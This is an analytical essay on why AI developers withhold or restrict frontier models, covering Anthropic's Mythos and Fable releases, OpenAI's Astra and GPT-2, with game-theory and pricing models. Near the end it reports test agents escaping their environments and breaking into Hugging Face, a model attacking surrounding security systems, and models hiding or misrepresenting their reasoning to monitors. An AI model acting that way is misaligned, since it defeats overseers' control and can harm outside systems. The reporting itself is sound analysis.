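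Developers often have to cut prices as well. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to contractual discounts and to price cuts that came with new versions of its models. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use. These customers can often send their next request to another company without cancelling anything.

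But many customers don't move that easily. PitchBook argues that switching costs last much longer than benchmark leads. It credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for business coding, and notes that companies have built it into their systems for testing and releasing software. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. The same customers may have been spending more with OpenAI too, however.

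Switching costs make a short delay in release safer for a firm that already has customers but riskier for one still trying to attract them, because a customer that builds its systems around a competitor's model is hard to win over later.

Some customers may have switched to competitors in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some observers blamed a seasonal dip instead. Revenue still grew 47%, so large numbers of customers are unlikely to have left.

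### What investors can demand

Anthropic's shareholders can't vote to force a release. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

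Shareholders can still sell, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

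Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's original prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to rivals if its models didn't take over the work of building their successors. In the amended version, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast of delayed launches.

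Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause general releases and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A listed company can evidently hold back releases, at least while its founders control it. But Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and a company that pauses loses few sales until its next model would have been ready.

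Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that sometimes it doesn't.

OpenAI has its own reasons to show growth, since it expects to go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*.

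### Recruits, partners and users

Researchers like to see people use what they built, and a famous product helps a company hire. Staff who own shares also gain when sales grow. But restraint can attract recruits too. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures and has an interest in believing this, but withholding a dangerous model would plausibly attract some candidates and put off others.

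Partners such as Google and Amazon, which offer Claude on their cloud platforms, want new models to sell. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, so it has good reason to keep Google happy. Contracts can also give a partner access to a model that nobody else can buy. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A deal like that makes it harder to keep a model entirely in-house, but doesn't oblige the developer to sell it to the public.

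Developers also learn from how customers use a released model. Anthropic's staff mostly write code and do AI research, so they won't discover how well a model handles a hospital's records or an insurer's claims. In four of the interviews, people mentioned the value of outsiders' expertise, including that of customers who find uses the developer would never have thought of. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data, but a developer can still see which products sell and hear complaints about failures. A few hundred selected users can provide some of this information, but they are less likely than millions of users to find rare problems.

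### When each firm waits for the other

How much a delay costs depends on what competitors do. Suppose firms A and B each have a finished model and must decide whether to release it. The table shows A's gain and then B's, in billions of dollars, using invented numbers:

| | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

If both hold back, customers keep buying the old models and both firms use their chips for research. If A releases alone, it takes some of B's customers, but it has to pay for safeguards and divert chips from research. A therefore prefers to match B's choice, whether B holds back (4 versus 3) or releases (2 versus −1). Economists call this an assurance game, in which both firms are better off if both hold back, but neither wants to do so alone.

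If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is better for A when

4p − (1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means p must be above 75%. With four rivals, and the same losses if any of them releases, A would need to be about 93% confident in each one, assuming they decide independently. Secrecy makes this worse, because A can't see whether its rivals have a finished model at all.

If releasing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better to release whether or not B did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms would need an enforceable agreement because trust would no longer be enough. Which game they are in depends mainly on how many customers switch when only one firm releases a new model, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

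Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordination would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company so they could check whether it keeps its promises. He concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to keep products off the market.

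OpenAI's safety policy includes a version of this reasoning. The Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Keeping a finished model in reserve

A firm can also finish a model, keep it for internal use and release it when a competitor releases one. Until then, its researchers can use the chips that would have served the model to customers, and its existing product keeps selling at the old price. Arrow's 1962 paper contains a related argument that monopolists gain less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits they already earn.

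Having a model ready in reserve makes holding back safer. Suppose firm A can answer B's release within days, so that it gains 1.5 when B releases first instead of losing 1. Holding back is then the better choice whenever A thinks B is more than 33% likely to hold back too, compared with 75% without the reserve. B also has less to gain by releasing first if it knows that A can respond so quickly.

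But staying ready costs money, because the firm has to finish its safeguards, test the product and have chips available for a sudden rush of customers. If these preparations cost $0.3 billion whatever B does, the required confidence rises to 53%. The model's lead also loses three-quarters of its value during a year in reserve, assuming a six-month half-life, and the competitor's new model may be better anyway.

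Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. In March 2023 it said it had begun offering Claude to outsiders because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and become the best-known AI company. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance at similar success, though an earlier release might not have achieved it.

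### Releases that competitors hurried

Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from general use. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. On February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google's own advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Although Google already had the model, it didn't have a product ready, and the public didn't get Bard until March 21.

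OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The report is good evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests to meet a deadline. Google's conference may have set that deadline, but this is only a natural guess from the dates.

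DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it had already planned to launch the model around then, so R1 may have had little effect on the timing.

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI about two weeks later, and GPT-5.2 followed on December 11. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the launch forward. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

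In the OpenAI cases, competition probably moved launches by days or weeks, and the company was going to sell the models anyway. LaMDA is more relevant to withholding, because Google had withheld it for well over a year and had no public launch in sight until a competitor forced one.

### Who can afford to wait

Even a developer that depends on model sales can operate for a time on investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it at the end of June. Kedrosky notes that the company earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, more than its operating losses.

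Some of the researchers interviewed expected units of large technology companies to have more freedom to keep models internal, and Google's advertising did pay for LaMDA. But ChatGPT threatened the search engine that earns much of that advertising money. Losing chatbot sales would have hurt Google far less than letting people get used to asking a competitor's chatbot.

A few developers have raised money without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that his company was closer to its larger rivals in research computing than it seemed, because they used so much of their computing to serve customers. Having no product is a real advantage in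 that respect, but $3 billion is less than Anthropic spent on short-term computing in a single quarter, partly with revenue from customers. Sutskever also said in the interview that the plan might change, partly because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work.

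## Premium tiers, limited previews and vetted access

A developer that doesn't want to sell a model to everyone can still earn money from it through a limited release or a restricted public version. Anthropic tried both with its Mythos models in 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it offered the model only through a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access, and all had to limit their use to cybersecurity. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the model.

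The list price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model on general sale, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for participants. Split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations, that comes to $2 million each, enough to generate 16 billion tokens. Anthropic therefore probably earned little from the programme at first, and may have lost money on it, but it did get publicity. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join.

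| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25 / $125 |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | $25 / $125 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

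The June 2 expansion brought in suppliers of power, water and health care from more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for Mythos 5.1 instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and teams choose the one that suits their work.

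The US government interrupted this expansion on June 12, when it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to an unnamed source in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access for 100+ trusted organisations* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Evidently, a developer that knows who its customers are can resume sales sooner after an order like this.

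### One model, two products

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds filters for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier model development. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

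Anthropic's own apps send a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user about the switch. The API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has turned on this fallback. Customers have less reason to leave if they get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

Anthropic found that the filters came on in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers therefore got nearly everything Mythos 5 could do, but people who work in security lost its main attraction. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagging took 27 turns on average, so a user might get some help from the stronger model first.

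The filters also became stricter. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, but it gives cybersecurity results only for Mythos 5.2.

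### OpenAI's version for vetted users

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a model OpenAI had released publicly the month before. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that extra training made this version refuse fewer security requests and enabled it to analyse compiled programs without source code.

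In May, OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-5.5, at three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The ordinary model declines to write an attack that uses the flaw. With Trusted Access, it writes one for a test server but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack against a live target for customers whose work includes authorised break-in tests. OpenAI intended this version to be more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

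OpenAI was therefore restricting what people could do with a model already on sale. In April, Anthropic was withholding its strongest model even from customers who wanted it only for accounting or web design. Two months later, with Fable 5, it adopted an arrangement much like OpenAI's. Security work is a small part of what customers buy, so a developer that restricts only that part keeps most of its sales.

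### What a restricted release does for the developer

The value of a general release is V = M + S − O − G − F, where M is the sales margin, S is the strategic benefits, and O, G and F are the costs of diverted chips, stronger rivals and safeguards. A limited release reduces every term, but not equally. Suppose a general release would bring in a margin of $10 billion, use chips that would be worth $6 billion to research, and cost another $5 billion through stronger rivals and safeguards. Leaving S aside, V is −$1 billion. If the best-paying customers account for $4 billion of the margin, and serving only them costs $1 billion in chips and $1 billion in everything else, a limited release is worth $2 billion. It is then a better choice than either withholding the model or selling it to everyone.

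| Form of access | Use of chips | Price | Copying by rivals | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited partners (Mythos Preview) | Developer adds customers as capacity allows | High, offset by credits | Few users, all known | Small |
| Vetted version beside a filtered public one (Mythos 5 and Fable 5) | Little saving, since the public uses the same model | The same for both | Filters and identity checks make it harder | Most of what an unfiltered release would earn |
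| Finished product (Claude Security) | Limited to one kind of job | Can reflect the value of the job | Customers see only selected outputs | From one market |
| Expensive subscription (ChatGPT Pro) | Reserved for those who pay | High flat fee | Little protection, since a copier can subscribe | From heavy users, though they cost more to serve |

Claude Security goes furthest in letting customers benefit from a model without giving them access to it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that customers receive results such as a flaw or a patch but can't make the model carry out an attack. A rival would learn much less from those results than from unrestricted conversation with the model.

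ChatGPT Pro restricts access by price alone. OpenAI launched it in December 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of its Plus plan, and included a version of the o1 reasoning model that used more computing power on each answer. In February 2025, Pro subscribers got GPT-4.5 before Plus subscribers because, Altman said, OpenAI had run out of chips. But a flat fee doesn't limit use, and in January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it more than expected.

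Anthropic gave customers who paid by the token full access to Fable 5 from launch day. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would pay extra for what they used. Anthropic promised to make it a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity.

### Charging more to those who value the model most

Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges customers different prices for reasons other than cost. Selling two versions of a model makes this easier. Suppose 1,000 security companies would each pay up to $50,000 a year for a model, and a million other customers would each pay up to $200. If the developer can set only one price, it earns the most by charging everyone $200, which brings in $200.2 million.

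Now suppose it also makes a filtered version, still worth $200 to ordinary customers but only $10,000 to a security company. A security company that buys the filtered version for $200 gains $9,800, so it will pay up to $40,200 for the full version, which would give it the same gain. Total revenue rises to $240.2 million. If the filters made the public version useless for security work, the developer could charge the full $50,000, so a developer that prices this way has a commercial reason to make its filters too strict.

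Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at the same price per token, so a security company paid nothing extra for the unfiltered version. Anthropic does charge twice the normal rate for a fast mode of Mythos 5.2, at $16 and $80 per million tokens, presumably in part because serving each user faster costs more.

### When a developer competes with its customers

A developer can also discriminate through the quality of what it sells. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells access to app makers while running an app of its own. It can give its own app faster answers, longer inputs or extra features. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of something its rivals need to weaken them. In the model, the developer serves itself better than its customers if

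α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

where

- α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI service, as opposed to the app maker's own work
- m is the developer's profit margin on its own app
- s₀ is that app's market share, and s is the share of each rival app
- p is the price that app makers pay for access
- ρ is the probability that a rival app enters the market, and η measures how strongly this depends on the service it gets
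- q is the quality of the service that rivals get

The left side is what the developer gains by attracting users to its own app, by improving that app and letting competing apps get worse. The right side is the access revenue it loses when worse service drives app makers away. A developer has the strongest incentive to favour itself when its app is profitable and its customers can't easily leave. It has more to lose if it earns most of its money from access or its customers can easily switch. This gives Anthropic a reason to treat companies like Cursor well even though Claude Code competes with them. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic was failing to do so.

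The model has only one AI developer, a set of identical rival apps, and users who weigh quality and price according to a standard formula. In reality an app maker can move to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the model represents that possibility only through η. Besanson acknowledges that the incentive weakens when software lets customers switch easily between developers.

Besanson also applies the model to individual companies but describes the results as illustrative, because several inputs are judgments. The results deserve little weight, because the reported figure for Google is inconsistent with the model. For Google, Besanson sets α at 0.8, m at 0.4 and the number of rivals at 20, and reports a gap in service quality of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, the gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets at 1. With those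 inputs, the left side can't exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share, and subtracting the right side makes the gap even smaller. The condition is useful for showing the direction of each incentive's effect, but it isn't useful for ranking companies.

### Adding a restricted tier

Besanson extends the model to a developer that keeps its best model for selected partners. Two quantities describe the restriction:

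τ = (capability of the restricted model − capability of the public one) ÷ capability of the restricted model

κ = share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model

Besanson finds that the developer's gain from foreclosure rises with the tier gap (τ) whenever some customers are excluded, and with partner exclusivity (κ) whenever there is a gap. A stronger model puts excluded app makers further behind, and excluding more of them sends more users to the developer's own app.

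This doesn't mean a developer should exclude everyone, because the proof counts the users the developer's app gains but not the access fees, part of M, that it gives up by turning customers away. Besanson also argues that ordinary competition doesn't erode the advantage while the developer keeps the model restricted. That holds only while no other developer sells something as good, and in June Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

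For Mythos Preview, Besanson puts τ in cybersecurity between 0.25 and 0.40. The figure depends heavily on the test. Since Fable 5 hands most security work to Opus 4.8, the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 give a rough tier gap for June:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.07 |
| Progress towards a working attack on Chrome's engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% | 0.49 |
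| Writing a working attack on Firefox's engine | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0.90 |

A company that only wants to find flaws in its own code loses little by using the public product, but one that tests defences by attacking them loses a lot. Anthropic later made it easier to look for flaws. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the filters on Claude Opus 5 to be triggered about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, and that it allowed searches for flaws in source code but still blocked attempts to exploit them.

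Besanson's value of 0.95 for κ doesn't match the definition. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so admitting 50 organisations left out 99.98% of them, and admitting 200 left out 99.93%. This share barely changed when access quadrupled, and it doesn't reflect that the organisations admitted were among the largest in the world. A share weighted by spending would be more informative, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to calculate it.

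### Large companies and smaller defenders

Giving a powerful model to selected partners can help companies that are already dominant. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described Glasswing as limited to "a few major technology companies". That leaves out the 40 or more other organisations, but the named partners were mostly very large companies, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. OpenAI said in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that OpenAI's approach would let in defenders such as local water utilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI was promoting a competing product, but the objection is reasonable.

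The case for starting with large organisations is that many people depend on their software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small firms that never had access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that the main bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. A small company without security staff might get little from a long list of possible flaws.

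These shared fixes don't remove every advantage the partners gain. Because the terms allowed only security work, Apple couldn't use Mythos Preview to design a better phone. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could help them improve those products while smaller competitors had to use weaker models. Besanson's model gives a reason to worry about this. In the model, though, society can still gain from a restriction that profits the developer if unrestricted access would cause great damage and the restriction prevents much of it. Besanson credits Anthropic with stating its purpose, including direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promising wider access once it had safeguards.

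Early access helps defenders only if it comes before attackers have similar tools. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its application programme for Mythos opened on October 6, about a week after it warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Smaller teams had some help before then from Claude Security and Opus models with looser filters for vetted users, but most of the early access to the strongest model went to organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Putting those organisations first was justified by the benefits of shared fixes, but a capable small security firm shouldn't have had to wait six months to apply.

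## Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview, but the restriction also reduced the number of chips needed to serve the model and made it harder to copy. A developer with several reasons to hold a model back can truthfully announce only the one that sounds best. Outsiders can learn more from who the developer lets use the model, what it lets them do, and what has changed by the time it lifts the restriction.

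### What each motive predicts

A developer that fears misuse by customers can still let its own staff use the model, because it knows who they are and can supervise them. It should also give access to outsiders it trusts, and open the model to everyone once its filters can block dangerous requests.

Filtering customers' requests helps much less if the developer fears the model's own behaviour, such as an agent breaking into other systems to finish a task. The agent could do that while working for staff, so internal use should be restricted too. The developer may also have to stop training the model.

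A developer that is short of chips is likely to limit how much customers use the model, by price or quota, regardless of what they use it for. It is likely to lift those limits when new chips arrive.

A developer that fears copying has a reason to keep its model's answers from rivals, but not to hide what the model achieves. It can publish discoveries and sell finished products, which reveal much less than the answers do, while denying other AI companies access to the model.

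| Reason for withholding | Use by staff | Outsiders who get access | What ends the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by customers | Free | Those the developer can vet | Better filters |
| The model's own behaviour | Restricted | Few, under close monitoring | Evidence that the model behaves well |
| Too few chips | Free, or rationed by value | Those who pay most | New capacity |
| Copying by rivals | Free | Customers who don't build AI models | Rivals catching up |

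A firm that withholds a model for fear of misuse is hard to distinguish from one that wants to keep the model for its own research. In both cases, staff use the model heavily and the public doesn't, and a firm that wants a research lead can keep saying that its filters aren't ready.

A firm can also withhold a model for both safety and commercial reasons. Suppose it will have good filters in June and enough chips in August. If it cares about both, it will release the model in August, and outsiders will conclude that only chips mattered. The release date shows which obstacle was removed last, but there may have been others.

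### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly by the standards of the time. It published only the smallest version, with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news and spam and to impersonate others. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

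A chip shortage can't explain why OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2, because people would run the weights on their own computers, at no cost to OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers kept working with the model, and the company shared the full version with a few universities. Both facts fit a fear of misuse better than a fear of the model itself.

Fear of copying is harder to rule out as a reason for withholding GPT-2. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description. After that, OpenAI could prevent little misuse or copying by waiting, so its release of the full model in November is consistent with either concern.

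Critics have long suspected that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's handling of Mythos with how OpenAI promoted GPT-2's abilities in 2019 while withholding the model. Publicity would explain OpenAI's dramatic announcement better than it explains the nine months of staged releases. But OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and gave up no revenue by waiting, so even if its fear of misuse was sincere, the episode is a poor guide to what a company does when billions of dollars in sales are at stake.

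### Mythos Preview and the shortage theory

Anthropic stood to lose sales by restricting Mythos in April 2026. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported sceptics' suspicion that the company did so because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Anthropic answered that its motive was purely safety.

The suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic was cutting customers' quotas at peak hours that spring and had well-known reliability problems. Lee adds that outside analysis suggested Mythos was less dangerous than advertised, though some skeptics had judged it by the weaker early version.

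Anthropic's terms for Mythos Preview are the best evidence that a chip shortage was not its main reason for restricting access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. If Anthropic had only wanted to save chips, it would have let JPMorganChase use its share for anything. Anthropic also chose partners that maintain important software, when it could have auctioned the same access to the highest bidders.

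The $100 million in free credits is not strong evidence that Anthropic had enough chips, because it could have supplied them even during a severe shortage. At list price, the credits covered 800 billion output tokens, or about 150,000 a second if partners had used them all in the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. A model with two trillion parameters could produce tokens at that rate with roughly 500 H100 chips in short conversations, or 11,000 in long agent jobs. Anthropic's deal with xAI alone covers the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

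The way the restriction ended is more informative. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale within two weeks of reporting that its safeguards had improved enough. The company still had so few chips that it limited the model in subscriptions. So Anthropic released the model when the safeguards were ready and used prices to manage the shortage. The shortage may still have eased during the spring, since Fable 5 cost customers 60% less per token than Mythos Preview.

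Fear of copying explains the April restriction less well, because the partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all build AI models. But Anthropic added filters against distillation and AI development to the public version in June, so it was thinking about rivals by then.

Anthropic's stated worry about Mythos was hackers, and most hacking requests to Fable 5 are routed to an older model, so selling Fable is consistent with that worry. Stratechery relays the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. That would be a good objection if Anthropic had mainly feared what the model might do by itself, but it had given its staff an early version in February after a 24-hour check.

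Fear of misuse therefore explains why Anthropic didn't sell Mythos Preview's full hacking abilities to everyone. It is less clear why customers who wanted the model for accounting had to wait until June. Anthropic needed time to build filters, but a shortage would have caused the same wait, and nobody outside the company knows whether better filters in April would have led to an earlier release.

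### Astra

OpenAI restricted its own researchers as well as its customers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

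The announcement came soon after OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks and had once broken into Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI still stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it didn't restart its largest run until August 28. It also began monitoring the models more closely. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

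Fear of the model's behaviour explains these steps much better than any commercial motive. A firm short of chips might pause training to serve more customers, but it wouldn't spend a fifth more on monitoring. If the firm had wanted a research lead, it would have kept its researchers working.

OpenAI ended the delay after reporting progress on the dangers it had named. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test measured how often a model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra was on sale by the end of September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

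OpenAI was also following a rule it had made in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Such a rule is harder to adapt to immediate needs, although OpenAI wrote it and judges its own compliance.

The delay also served OpenAI's own interests. Another break-in could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation while the Trump administration was working out how to review models before release, so the same precautions protected both the public and the company. How much OpenAI gave up by waiting is also unclear, because it had announced no earlier launch date. Still, of the cases here, Astra's most clearly shows safety changing what a developer did.

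### Anthropic's pauses in November

Amodei's November 30 essay announced several kinds of restraint that are easy to confuse. The pause on general releases applies to models that are ready or nearly ready to sell, while the six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

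Anthropic's pause on releases until the misuse classifiers improve is consistent with fear of misuse, but equally consistent with a wish to save chips or keep a research lead. The test will be whether Anthropic releases the models soon after the classifiers improve, and whether it offers them to vetted customers in the meantime. The announcement is only days old, so it is too early to judge either.

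The limit on internal use is stronger evidence that Anthropic feared the model itself, because its own researchers lost some of the benefit of a better assistant. The strength of that evidence depends on how strict the limit was and how long it lasted. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access to the company and may be able to find out.

Lotz reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Customer misuse doesn't explain the delay, because the model didn't exist yet. Alignment work addresses the model's own behaviour. Securing the weights has both a safety and a commercial purpose, since a thief could remove the safeguards and would also have the company's most valuable property.

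The delay may have other explanations. It frees chips at a company that had just spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on expensive short-term computing, though nothing published suggests this was the reason. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, some experts thought them overblown, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

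Besides changing a date, Anthropic had, by Nolan's account, moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A firm that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to give up so many of its model builders. The transfers support Amodei's account, but they don't show whether saving money or chips also played a part.

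### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

The sources were mostly worried about the models themselves. They said the strongest ones had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Yet one option under debate was to keep future models for internal use. That would prevent misuse by customers, but a model that deceives its monitors would still be working on the company's own systems and perhaps on its next model.

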